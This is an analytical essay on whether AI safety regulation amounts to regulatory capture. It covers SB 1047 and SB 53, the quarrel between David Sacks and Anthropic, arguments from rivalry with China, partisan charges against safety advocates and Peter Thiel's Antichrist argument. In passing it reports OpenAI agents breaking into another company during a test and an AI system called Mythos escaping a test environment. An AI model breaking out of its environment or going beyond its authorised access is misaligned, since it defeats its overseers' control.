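| Challenger | $600 million | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| Market leader | $20 billion | 0.05% | 0.05% |

Without an exemption, compliance takes a share of the start-up's revenue 400 times as large as the leader's. The leader might even gain if the law drives away a rival that would have taken 1 percent of its sales, since it would keep $200 million in revenue while spending $10 million to comply. A company can therefore have a selfish reason to want a rule that costs it money.

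The exemption removes the cost for the start-up, the leader's smallest rival, but not for the leader. It does not help the challenger, whose burden is still about 33 times the leader's. How much a safety law protects the leader therefore depends heavily on where legislators set the exemption threshold and how many serious competitors are just above it.

Testing before release takes time as well as money. If a start-up with no other product spends $4 million a month, a three-month wait uses up $12 million before its first sale, while the market leader keeps selling last year's model. Licensing adds another risk for the start-up, because the officials who decide which companies may enter the market may find it safer to approve one their agency already knows.

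Safety rules can be especially hard on developers of open-weight AI models, who publish their models' trained parameters so that others can run and change them. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can watch for misuse, block a customer or withdraw the model. An open-weight developer can't do any of this for copies on other people's machines, so a duty to monitor use or shut a model down, or liability for what later users do, is much harder for it to bear. Safety advocates worry more about open-weight models for the same reason, since nobody can recall one that turns out to help people make biological weapons. A heavier burden on open-weight developers therefore doesn't by itself show that a rule was meant to protect closed models.

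### The case against SB 1047

These arguments had their first big test in the 2024 fight over SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed. Andreessen Horowitz and the start-up investor Y Combinator campaigned against it. The bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, far more than nearly any start-up can spend, so the investors' best argument was about indirect effects. Most start-ups build products on models trained by others, and many use open-weight models from large companies such as Meta. If liability deterred those companies from publishing their models, start-ups would have to rent access to closed models from other companies.

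Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, made a similar argument in Fortune in August 2024. She wrote that developers would hold back code if they had to answer for other people's misuse of it, and that academic research would suffer. Andreessen Horowitz had invested in her start-up, World Labs, but universities that depend on open models shared her concern without having that financial tie. Wiener amended the bill to meet some of these objections. Developers would have to be able to shut down only the copies of a model they controlled, and a company that spent at least $10 million modifying someone else's model would take over responsibility for the result. The original developer could still be liable for what happened after cheaper modifications, so the amendments only partly resolved open-weight developers' objections.

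Opponents of such bills often say that lawmakers should regulate uses of AI rather than the models themselves. This would help start-ups less than it seems to, because they are much more likely to adapt a model for hospitals or banks than to train one at the frontier. It may not be safer either. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) presents a mathematical model in which a regulator sets minimum safety standards, one company chooses how safe and capable to make a general-purpose AI system, and a specialist company then adapts it. In this model, weak rules for the specialist alone can backfire, while suitable standards for both companies can make the product safer and better than it would be without regulation. The result is theoretical, and it depends on the regulator choosing the right standards.

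OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047, which is further evidence against the capture theory, because a barrier to entry should have helped them. Lansing (2026), in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*, writes that Anthropic also opposed the bill and later endorsed the far weaker SB 53. In fact, Anthropic withheld its support in July 2024 and asked for changes. After Wiener made many of them, Anthropic told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Anthropic may still have acted out of self-interest, since a company may resist a rule that is expensive to follow but accept a cheaper one. But this history makes it unlikely that SB 1047 was a scheme by the leading companies to shut out small ones.

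### Sacks against Anthropic

David Sacks, a venture investor who was then the White House's AI adviser, made Anthropic the main target of the charge. In May 2025 he said on All-In, a podcast he co-hosts, that loss of control and mass unemployment were legitimate worries but that Anthropic was hyping them beyond the evidence. He suspected "an agenda here that people should be concerned about", according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), an admiring account of his campaign.

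The quarrel became prominent that October, when Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published a speech he had given at a conference in Berkeley. In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, Clark (2025) compared people to a child who is afraid of shapes in the dark. The child turns on the light and finds a pile of clothes, but people who look closely at AI find "true creatures". He called himself an optimist about how far the technology would go and also "deeply afraid", partly because AI systems had begun to write some of the code for their successors. His proposal was fairly mild. He wanted the public to make companies publish data on jobs, mental health and the misbehaviour of their systems. He also said that a public crisis "gives policymakers air cover for more ambitious things", which a suspicious reader could take as a plan to use a crisis to pass stronger rules.

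Sacks replied on X the next day that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy" that was damaging start-ups, as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. Clark called the attack perplexing and said that Anthropic agreed with the administration about many things. A week later, Amodei replied at greater length, saying that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers and that SB 53, which the company had supported, exempted developers with yearly revenue below $500 million.

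In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, Albergotti (2025) concluded from years of judging what companies say about themselves that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it". According to Albergotti, the safety commentator Liron Shapira agreed that Anthropic's staff are sincerely worried but called the company hypocritical. Shapira argued that Anthropic benefits from presenting safety as a problem and that building AI anyway makes it acceptable for everyone else to do so.

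By August 2026 the argument had moved from publishing information to testing models before release. Sacks, who had left his White House post, said that Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, were behind a plan for a "FINRA for AI". FINRA is the body through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves under government supervision. Sacks said self-regulation was "a total fig leaf" for a new agency that would test and approve models. He called it a "DMV for AI", after the state offices that issue driving licences and are known for long queues. He predicted that models would wait in line, China would win and the result would be "pure regulatory capture".

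On the same podcast, the investor Gavin Baker repeated a rumour that Amodei had said Anthropic "might be the only private company in the world at some point". An Anthropic executive called this "Complete and utter nonsense", and Baker attributed it only to people he trusted, so it is poor evidence of anyone's intentions. Amodei replied on X that Anthropic tries hard to propose rules that slow down frontier companies while helping smaller competitors, through exemptions based on revenue, training costs or how advanced a model is. He did not address the rumour. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*, recounts the exchange, which ended with Sacks writing that Amodei thinks frontier AI is "too powerful to distribute", while his own side thinks it is "too powerful to centralize".

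Kahn sided with Amodei. He noted that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants even though each has to follow health, labour and liability rules, and that these rules benefit the public even if big chains find them easier to follow. This is a good answer to the claim that regulation must end competition. It is less relevant to the problem of an approval queue, because the agency Sacks describes would have to approve every new model, while restaurants can add dishes without an inspector's approval.

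The proposals have since become stronger. On 30 November Amodei published a second part of "We Must Pace the Frontier", calling for mandatory safety tests, government authority to block training and releases, and a limit on how fast AI systems may improve themselves. Sacks replied that the capture "could not be more obvious" and contrasted Amodei's "high-minded words" with the work of his lobbyists.

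### Whom the laws cover

SB 53 applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Only those with yearly revenue above $500 million have to publish a full safety framework. Smaller developers above the computing threshold must still publish basic information about each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents. A start-up that builds an app on someone else's model has no obligations under the law. New York's amended RAISE Act uses the same revenue threshold. The FRONTIER Act would set a much lower revenue threshold, but its $1 billion spending test would still exempt nearly every start-up from the safety framework and yearly audit.

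Neither the Californian nor the New York law requires a licence or official approval before release. Their main costs fall on Anthropic and a handful of its largest competitors. Sacks's complaint about start-ups is stronger against broader state laws such as Colorado's, which covered companies that merely used AI in decisions about jobs or loans, but that law concerns discrimination rather than frontier models.

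The thresholds do not answer every version of the charge, because legislators can lower them later. The thresholds also do not help a company large enough to challenge Anthropic but small enough for compliance costs to matter, or a start-up that depends on a large company's open-weight models. Wilcox (2026), a software engineer writing in The Blaze, argues that Anthropic's business depends on keeping its models closed and expensive, which makes open-weight models its "worst nightmare". Amodei says he wants rules that leave room for such models while addressing their particular risks. SB 53 does not forbid publishing a model's parameters, so for now Wilcox's complaint is about restrictions Anthropic might seek rather than any it has obtained.

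Requiring official approval would leave more room for regulatory capture than the laws passed so far, as some safety researchers acknowledge. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) compares detailed rules with "safety cases", in which a developer makes a structured, evidence-based argument that its system is safe enough. Safety cases ease the knowledge problem because regulators don't have to specify every precaution in advance. But judging a safety case is partly subjective. The paper acknowledges that reviewers might have more room to do favours and that regulators might come to rely more on the industry for information. Supporters of flexible oversight have to accept some of this risk or find a way to limit it, for example by publishing the reviewers' reasons.

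### What sincerity can show

In October 2026 the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander responded to the theory that AI companies' warnings are a commercial trick. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) considers three versions of the theory and calls them all "clearly false". In the first, companies advertise their products by calling them dangerous. In the second, they distract people from present harms such as plagiarism. In the third, which is the most popular, they want regulatory capture.

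Alexander begins with experts who have no company to protect. In a large survey of researchers, most of them academics, more than half put the chance of human extinction or a similar loss of control at 10 percent or more. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for their work on deep learning, both began warning the public in 2023. Alexander says neither belonged to a major AI company, which is true of Bengio but of Hinton only after he left Google. He also lists people who were willing to give up money to speak. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, even though refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. By contrast, Yann LeCun, who shared the award with Hinton and Bengio, runs a $3 billion AI company and says he isn't worried.

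He then turns to the company leaders' own past. In October 2013 Amodei took part in a long recorded discussion with Yudkowsky and others about the danger from superintelligent AI. OpenAI did not yet exist, and Amodei did not work in the technology industry. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he told the 80,000 Hours podcast that he feared an arms race in which companies would neglect safety, and hoped they could be made to cooperate. Amodei's 2026 proposal to coordinate on the speed of progress is therefore close to what he wanted nine years earlier.

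Finally, Alexander argues that such plots would be "incredibly dumb". Even some hostile readers find the supposed strategy puzzling. One commenter on an article attacking both Anthropic and its safety critics wrote that no major company would do this to itself, and compared it to vaccine makers announcing that vaccines are unsafe.

What Amodei said in 2013 is strong evidence that he did not invent his fears to sell a product or win a regulation. It is much weaker evidence about regulatory capture, because Andreessen had already granted that many of the people giving warnings would pass a polygraph test. It also cannot explain why Anthropic prefers one clause to another in a 2026 bill. Someone may honestly believe that AI is dangerous, found a company because of that belief, and later find the arguments for rules that suit the company a little more persuasive than they should. Independent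 experts can confirm that a danger is worth taking seriously without having any view on who should pay for an audit, so their support does not settle the matter either.

### Safety advocates against Anthropic

Some of the harshest criticism of Anthropic's motives comes from the safety movement. On 18 November 2026, the day before the company's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The statement concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". Its signatories say that Anthropic warns of AI that improves itself and escapes human control, "yet races to build it first". They accuse the company of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff while quietly weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for "self-serving regulation".

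Andreessen wrote in 2023 that people should watch the actions, not the words, of those who build AI while warning about it. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, is on the other side of the debate but applied the same test to Anthropic. He said in The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026) that the company's leaders warn of human extinction in public while telling investors that self-improving AI is their "competitive advantage". According to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company*, its IPO filing described a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of its model Claude helps to build the next. In February, Anthropic had also dropped a commitment to pause development unilaterally if it lacked adequate safeguards.

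The signatories did not all mean the same thing by "self-serving regulation." The phrase could refer to rules that are too weak or rules that are too strict for open-weight developers, so people with either complaint could sign. The signatories include the heads of PauseAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who want AI development to stop, as well as Guillaume Verdon, who became known online for urging faster development, and Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, whose business depends on open models. The Center for AI Safety made a more specific charge. It alleged that Anthropic had tried to weaken AI bills in California and New York, which is nearly the opposite of Sacks's accusation that the company was behind too many state rules.

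Some signatories have competing interests, such as Igor Babuschkin, who runs a rival AI company. Still, if AI safety groups existed mainly to protect Anthropic, their leaders would be unlikely to attack it just before a share sale that valued it at about $1.5 trillion. Dossier, a publication hostile to both sides, explained the statement as a quarrel between two factions that each want control over AI, one through Anthropic and the other through a government ban. That explanation describes a real disagreement about who should have power, which is inconsistent with the simpler claim that the campaigners work for the company.

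Scholars have described a kind of regulatory capture that doesn't require licences. Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), most of whose concerns were about capture that leads to weak regulation, no regulation, or rules that favour some goals over others. Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025) that safety techniques can help companies avoid oversight. When a company designs the tests for its models and offers them as proof of responsibility, it encourages lawmakers to rely on voluntary standards that the industry controls. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, has said that Anthropic used a "veneer of safety" as marketing and paid too little attention to harm from AI already in use.

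A recent episode fits this account better than it fits Sacks's. In the autumn of 2026 someone leaked a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had drafted and shared with a few congressional offices. It would have preempted much state law. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal lobbying, replied that the company accepts preemption only in exchange for a very strong national standard, and that the draft left states free to protect children and whistleblowers. He promised to revise it so that states would keep more power over independent evaluators and the shutdown of models. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who favours strong AI safety rules, answered in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that the draft was "not a 'very strong federal standard.'" In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* he judged it stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some ways and weaker in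 others. He was not sure that passing it would be better than passing nothing, because it would have displaced so much state law.

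## Rivalry with China and party loyalty

When Sacks predicted that China would win while American models waited for approval, he was appealing to national power rather than economic freedom. These two concerns often lead people to the same conclusion about safety rules, but not always. A libertarian objects to most government control of AI, while a nationalist may welcome controls that hurt China, such as a ban on selling it advanced chips.

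*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) collects several versions of the argument. Vice President JD Vance told an AI summit in Paris in February 2025 that too much regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". He also warned that authoritarian regimes had stolen AI and used it to strengthen their armies and surveillance, and advised American allies not to work with them. Sacks had been blunter two weeks earlier, just after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model about as good as OpenAI's o1. He wrote that President Biden's executive order on AI, which Trump had just rescinded, "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same. (Obviously not.)"

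Trump's argument has changed little. In January 2025 the White House called the requirements in Biden's AI order onerous and a threat to American technological leadership. In late summer 2026 Trump wrote that China "could not be happier" with local campaigns against data centres, according to The Western Journal's *ChatGPT, Grok Officially Join Pentagon as Weapons of War*. Two weeks later, amid the uproar over Coxon's resignation, he said China had made clear it would "not stand in the way" of AI, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Will be bigger than internet’*.

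Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, reduces the argument to the claim that every extra month of speed is worth more to national security than any reduction in risk from oversight. This is true only if rules slow American companies enough to matter, the lead gained by going faster lasts, and the security it brings outweighs the danger from systems released with few safeguards. Sacks's post adds the premise that China will not restrain its own companies.

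Many people who want safety rules also want to stay ahead of China. Biden said in his farewell address that America, not China, must lead the world in AI. Amodei told a Senate hearing in 2023 that a pause would hand American power to adversaries "who do not share our values". Wanting to beat China therefore explains someone's opposition to regulation only if they also believe that regulation would make the United States lose its lead.

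### China's own rules

China has had binding rules on generative AI since August 2023. Companies must register their algorithms, pass security assessments and keep their systems' output in line with "core socialist values". Baidu had to hold back its chatbot, ERNIE Bot, for about six months while regulators assessed it. Abiri concludes that the "wild west" of Chinese AI is largely a myth. Sacks's "Obviously not" was wrong if he meant that China leaves its AI companies alone.

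But American safety advocates want different rules. The Chinese rules apply to services offered to the public and mostly govern what those services may output, so they do little about a dangerous model that a company trains and uses in private. Chinese regulators also relaxed them before they took effect, dropping a plan to license every service in advance. By March 2025, 346 services had registered, and Abiri reports that most of the leading models completed registration within weeks once the paperwork was standard. Angela Huyue Zhang, a legal scholar whom he cites, argues that China's lenient approach may give its companies a short-term advantage over American and European ones. China's record up to early 2025 shows that its government is willing to delay AI products for political control, but it is much weaker evidence that China would accept a delay to prevent a catastrophe.

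In September 2026, Trump cited Xi Jinping's opposition to restricting AI, but that same weekend China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, had warned that the technology threatened national security, according to NDTV Profit's *Trump's AI Message*.

Later that month Xi visited Washington, and the two governments agreed to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements, which are almost identical, except that the Chinese State Council wrote "AI" and the White House wrote "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI in general. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that he expected the two sides to share "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", as Sputnik's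 *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported. He also said they should have no illusions about their differences, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*.

Neither government promised to limit anything, so the talks do not refute the claim that China will keep racing. But they show that the Trump administration considers some AI risks serious enough to discuss with its main rival and thinks testing before release is worth learning about. Sacks could reply that he objects to compulsory approval, not to testing.

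### What a lead is worth

Abiri is less convincing when he argues that regulation need not slow companies down, because his evidence comes mostly from other industries. For example, the median time American regulators took to review a new drug fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 months after Congress reformed the process. But even a ten-month wait could wipe out a lead in AI, which Abiri himself says lasts only months. As evidence about AI, he cites a survey in which 57 percent of institutional investors named clear regulation as the main driver of growth, but the survey concerned digital assets, a category that includes cryptocurrencies. He concedes that badly designed rules can be expensive, as American banks found after the 2008 financial crisis.

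A better answer is that California's and New York's frontier AI laws require no approval before release, so they should cause very little delay.

Abiri draws on Stanford's AI Index to assess how long a lead in AI lasts. In January 2024 the best American model led the best Chinese one by 9.3 percent on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of rival chatbots. By February 2025 the lead was 1.7 percent, even though the United States had about ten times as much computing power for AI and nearly twelve times as much private investment. On MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 in a year. Some of that narrowing probably reflects the limits of the test, since two models that both score near the top cannot be far apart. The figures are also old for this field. Still, Abiri's explanations for the convergence are plausible: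 training becomes cheaper, companies publish open-weight models, and researchers take their knowledge with them when they change jobs.

If leads are short, speed brings less benefit, but a short lead is also easier to lose. How easily depends on whether a rule delays releases or slows research. Suppose American companies are six months ahead. A rule that holds back every finished model for one month reduces the lead to five months and no further, because research continues during the wait. A rule that slows research by 10 percent shortens the lead by a tenth of a month every month, so the lead is gone in five years. If the rule slows research by half, the lead lasts one year, and if it stops research altogether, six months. These invented figures overstate the loss somewhat, because Chinese companies learn from American ones and would also slow down if there were less to copy.

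A supporter of the race could reply that the convergence of 2024 is a poor guide to the future. AI systems now do part of the work of building their successors, so a lead of a few months might start to grow. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argued in 2018 that the first country to lead in AI would gain advantages that compound until nobody could catch up, and the Stanford figures don't rule this out.

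In that case, however, the leading country's ability to control what it has built matters even more. A military system is of little use if it does not follow orders, and OpenAI's agents had already broken into another company during a test. A rival can also steal the technology. In 2023 someone stole internal details of OpenAI's technology, and a model that Meta had meant for selected researchers leaked online. Rules that made companies guard their models better would protect the American lead.

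Abiri's title refers to the trap he sees in this race, in which each country drops its safeguards because it fears that the other will, and both become less safe no matter which is ahead. He concludes that the only way to win is not to play, but this is little help to a government whose rival keeps racing. The China argument is a serious objection to an American halt without a Chinese one, such as the pause that Sanders and Casar propose, but a weak objection to safety reports and incident reporting.

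Abiri also writes that the argument survives because it serves "powerful interests". OpenAI and Google used it in March 2025, when they asked the federal government for relief from state AI laws. This shows that the argument is useful to them, but it doesn't show that they disbelieve it, and it is even weaker evidence that Vance does.

### Chips for China

Chip exports are a better test of the motive, because a politician whose main concern is beating China should want to keep the best AI chips out of Chinese hands even when an American company loses sales. In December 2026 Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, appeared before the Senate Banking Committee to answer claims that his company had let advanced chips reach China. Republicans were as harsh as Democrats. Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska, a Trump ally, told him, "I don't believe a single word you say." Trump defended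 Huang on social media during the hearing, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump’s Iron Grip on the GOP Is Weakening on Capitol Hill*. Huang had resigned in November amid an espionage scandal, and Lau and colleagues report that Nvidia reinstated him eleven days later, after Trump lobbied its board.

The senators acted as people worried about China would. Trump's conduct is harder to reconcile with that worry, although he may think that a strong Nvidia matters more to American power than some lost chips, and he did say that the investigation should be tough. Anthropic has long lobbied to restrict chip exports to China. Wilcox criticizes this lobbying as a way to hamper competitors, then warns a few paragraphs later that China will "gladly take the lead" if Washington regulates AI. A writer concerned mainly with rivalry with China would at least have to explain how those two complaints fit together.

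### "Americanism, not effective altruism"

In the week after Amodei's essay, President Trump took up the charge that safety advocates are left-wing or un-American. On Sunday 13 September he called the push for regulation "treasonous" and said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, according to Truthout's *Describing Himself as a “Hoax Buster,” Trump Dismisses Legitimate AI Concerns*. In his "HOAX" post the next day, he grouped the warnings with the investigation of his 2016 campaign's links to Russia and his two impeachments, as The New Republic's *Trump Tries to Push AI Conspiracy in Order to Protect His Agenda* reported.

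In other posts that day he blamed "Radical Left Dumocrats" and said the people warning about AI were the same ones who had warned about climate change. He predicted, without offering evidence, that they would turn out to be working for people who did not have America's interests at heart.

The X account of the Pentagon's chief technology officer posted the Pentagon's slogan about effective altruism over a picture of Trump saluting, below a promise that America would keep dominating AI. Emil Michael, a Pentagon under secretary, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from "a deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian". Sacks spoke of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of organisations linked to effective altruism. Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, connects these attacks to the administration's argument that the movement's view of AI would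 make America fall behind China. Johnston found that others on X went further and accused the advocates of serving a "globalist" agenda.

Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, gave a milder reading of Trump's word "hoax", saying that the president was applying it to the claim that everyone would be dead in ten years. A person can think that extreme outcome unlikely and still want rules against lesser disasters. Johnson's reading also fits Trump's later conduct better than the original post does. Within about two weeks, Trump had agreed to the talks with China and signed an accord with technology executives. The accord relies largely on voluntary measures, such as having internal and external auditors assess safety, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

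Trump also gave a reason for suspicion, asking when an industry's leaders had ever called for regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". This conflicts with Sacks's claim that Anthropic wants regulation because it would profit from it. Both men could be right about different rules, but the same rule cannot both enrich Anthropic by protecting it from competitors and destroy it.

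The philosopher Peter Singer, whose 1972 essay on famine inspired the founders of effective altruism, at first took the Pentagon's post for satire. In *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz*, he points out that the movement began with students looking for the charities that save the most lives per pound. The charity evaluator GiveWell estimates that more than $2.6 billion in donations to the organisations it recommends will save over 340,000 lives. Singer shows that effective altruism is about much more than AI, but he does not address the narrower complaint about the part of the movement that funds AI policy work.

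### The evidence for the party charge

Wilcox gives the fullest version of that complaint. He notes that Anthropic hired Tarun Chhabra and Elizabeth Kelly, who had both worked in the Biden administration. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early backer of Anthropic, helps fund the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism through his philanthropy. Tarbell offers grants of $50,000 to $500,000 or more and has placed reporters in newsrooms such as the Guardian's. Wilcox also says a public relations firm was seeking interviews for Coxon the day after he resigned, and that the firm had worked with others who warn of AI catastrophe.

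The funders also have party ties. Moskovitz has long been one of the Democrats' biggest donors. Sam Bankman-Fried, who led a large investment in Anthropic in 2022, also gave heavily to Democrats, though another FTX executive, Ryan Salame, gave more than $20 million to Republicans. Scribner cites *Time* magazine's finding that Anthropic's early staff and funders had deep ties to effective altruism, although neither Amodei nor his sister Daniela, the company's president, has identified as an effective altruist.

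This evidence shows that many of the people and organisations know one another, that some of them share donors, and that several have worked for or given money to Democrats. Newspapers therefore have good reason to disclose Tarbell's grants, and readers have good reason to ask who arranged an interview. The evidence does not show that the concern about AI is a Democratic project. Companies routinely hire officials from the last administration because those people know how the government works. Ball went from Trump's White House to OpenAI, which is not evidence that OpenAI's products are Republican. Wilcox does not compare articles by Tarbell's fellows with other reporters' articles on the same subjects, which he would need to do to show that grants had slanted the news. The publicity for Coxon suggests planning, but people also hire publicists to promote views they sincerely hold.

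The charge that safety rules are mainly a way for Democrats to gain power also does not fit well with what Democrats in office have done. Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047, and Hochul weakened New York's RAISE Act before signing it. If the charge were true, both governors should have been more eager for such rules.

Supporters of regulation can be partisan too. At the Nvidia hearing, Senator Elizabeth Warren used Huang's conduct to argue that technology billionaires cannot police themselves. The chip scandal is a reason to enforce export controls, but it is little evidence of whether AI might escape human control. A Democrat who already distrusts Trump's allies in the industry may accept a weak argument for regulating them, just as a Republican may accept a weak argument against regulation because Trump made it.

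### Conservatives who want rules

The day after Trump's "hoax" post, Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill, according to Solender's (2026) *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, and Bernie Sanders both called for more oversight that week, according to Hale's (2026) *Senator Bernie Sanders and Trump ally Steve Bannon unite*. More than a dozen Republican lawmakers told the news channel MS NOW that they took the risks seriously. Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026) described this as a rare break with the president.

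They spoke before the midterm elections, when defying Trump was still politically risky, so their statements are better evidence of conviction than the attacks on Huang in December, which came after a heavy defeat had weakened the president's hold on his party. But telling a reporter that a risk is serious is much easier than voting for a bill, and Republicans who accept the danger may disagree about what to do.

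Thayer, of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump's movement, had argued in the Washington Examiner in May that conservatives have traditionally passed laws to protect the family, workers' wages and national security. He worried about children who form romantic attachments to chatbots, and about companies with political biases that could sway public opinion. He also cited Mythos's escape from a test environment and Amodei's estimate of a 25 percent chance of disaster. Thayer took this to mean the destruction of humanity, but Amodei had said that things might go "really, really badly". Trump dismissed this kind of warning as a hoax four months later.

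Distrust of the state leads some on the right to oppose Trump's AI policy too. In October he called people who resist AI "THE ENEMY". In *Trump Declares AI Holdouts “THE ENEMY” As Washington Targets Tech Critics*, published in the hard-right magazine The New American, Kyrylenko (2026) replied that technological ambitions do not override constitutional rights. A libertarian could use the same principle against a government that restricts AI.

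Conservatism is therefore too broad to explain the opposition. Free-market conservatives argue against regulation, populists and social conservatives argue for it, and nationalists are on both sides. Loyalty to Trump better explains some events, such as the defeat of Fiefia's bill in Utah. A committee with a Republican majority approved the bill without dissent, and it failed only after the White House attacked it. The legislators' principles are unlikely to have changed in between, although some senators may have had their own doubts. Loyalty does not explain everything either. Thierer was making the free-market case long before Trump entered politics, and Bannon supports Trump but wants tighter rules.

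Conservatives who break with the president have political interests too. Raw Story's *MAGA senator creating a mess for Trump over president's newest obsession* (2026), relaying a report by Politico, calls Hawley's campaign a "populist push". Hostility to AI companies can win votes when most Americans oppose building data centres near their homes. Hawley may well believe what he says about the danger, but his break with Trump is no better evidence of sincerity than another Republican's agreement with the president.

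## Religious and end-times arguments

The charge that safety advocates serve a "globalist" agenda also has a religious form, in which the danger is a world government ruled by the Antichrist, the tyrant or false messiah whom many Christians expect before the end of the world. Its best-known proponent is Peter Thiel, who co-founded PayPal and the data-analysis company Palantir and backed JD Vance's Senate campaign. Thiel explained the argument at length in two interviews that the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford, recorded in October 2024. He returned to it in a New York Times interview in 2025 and in four private lectures in San Francisco that autumn. The organisers told the audience to keep the lectures off the record, but The Washington Post's *What billionaire Peter Thiel said in his private ‘Antichrist lectures’* (2025) describes recordings that reporters obtained.

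### From fear to the Antichrist

Thiel accepts much of what safety advocates say about danger. He thinks nuclear weapons, engineered viruses and AI could all bring disaster, and he told the Hoover Institution that effective altruists were winning Silicon Valley's debate about AI. He dismissed talk of a godlike intelligence as "transhumanist nonsense". His own example of the danger was a drone that chooses its targets because the enemy can jam a human operator's signal.

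Thiel expects frightened people to give up freedom for protection. Two early twentieth-century novels, by the Russian philosopher Vladimir Solovyov and the English priest Robert Hugh Benson, describe a charismatic man who wins control of the world, but neither explains convincingly why everyone submits. Thiel calls this a plot hole and says the events of 1945 supplied the missing explanation. Once people knew that weapons could destroy the world, he argues, a leader could take power by talking constantly about Armageddon (the Bible's final battle) and offering "peace and safety".

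Thiel argues that no country can protect itself alone from a virus or an AI system built elsewhere, so the protection would have to be global. He takes this argument from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose paper "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" discusses global governance as a way to control dangerous technologies. Thiel told the Hoover Institution that a government would have to "monitor every keystroke everywhere" to stop anyone from programming a dangerous AI.

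Such a government would have no rival to check it. Thiel compares it to an East Germany that nobody could escape, and suspects that taxes would be high. He considers it as big an existential risk as the technological ones because nobody could reverse it. He identifies this state with the Antichrist of prophecy, which implies that people who spread fear of catastrophe are helping to bring it about, even if they don't intend to. In the same interview, he said that the Antichrist would probably present himself as a great humanitarian and even "as an effective altruist".

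Thiel does not want technology to go unchecked either. He prefers the question "Antichrist or Armageddon?" to the early nuclear-age slogan "One world or none" because both answers to his question are plainly bad, which pushes people to look for a third. He admits that the technologies are dangerous but thinks doing without them is more dangerous, since people in an economy that has stopped growing will fight over what there is.

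### Scripture, Schmitt and Girard

The word "Antichrist" appears in the letters of John, which warn that an Antichrist is coming and that many have already come. Later Christians connected the term with figures in other books of the Bible, and Thiel draws on several of them.

| Passage | What it describes | Thiel's use of it |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel 7 | A kingdom that devours the whole earth, and a last king who speaks against God | The world state and its ruler |
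| Revelation 13 | A beast from the sea that the whole earth worships | The tyrant's worldwide power |
| 2 Thessalonians 2 | A "man of sin" who claims to be God, and something that holds him back | The katechon |
| 1 Thessalonians 5:3 | People saying "peace and safety" just before sudden destruction | The Antichrist's slogan |
| Daniel 12:4 | Many people running to and fro, and knowledge increasing | Scientific progress and globalisation |

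The katechon, Greek for "that which restrains", is the force that holds back the Antichrist. Paul does not say what it is, and the Church has never defined it. Christians long associated it with rulers who punish wrongdoing, and in the nineteenth century Cardinal Newman identified it with the existing framework of society and government. Peter Thiel's examples include the better side of the Roman Empire and Cold War anti-communism. He considers the United States a natural candidate for katechon and for Antichrist, because it leads both globalisation and the resistance to it.

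He adds technology to the list in *Voyages to the End of the World*, an essay he wrote with Sam Wolfe for the conservative religious magazine First Things. The theologian Douglas Farrow writes in *Corrupting the Katechon* (2026) that the essay ends by urging Christians to refuse both Antichrist and Armageddon and to pray for "new miracles, new technologies, and strange new possibilities". On Farrow's reading, the entrepreneur who innovates too fast for any world government to catch up becomes a kind of katechon.

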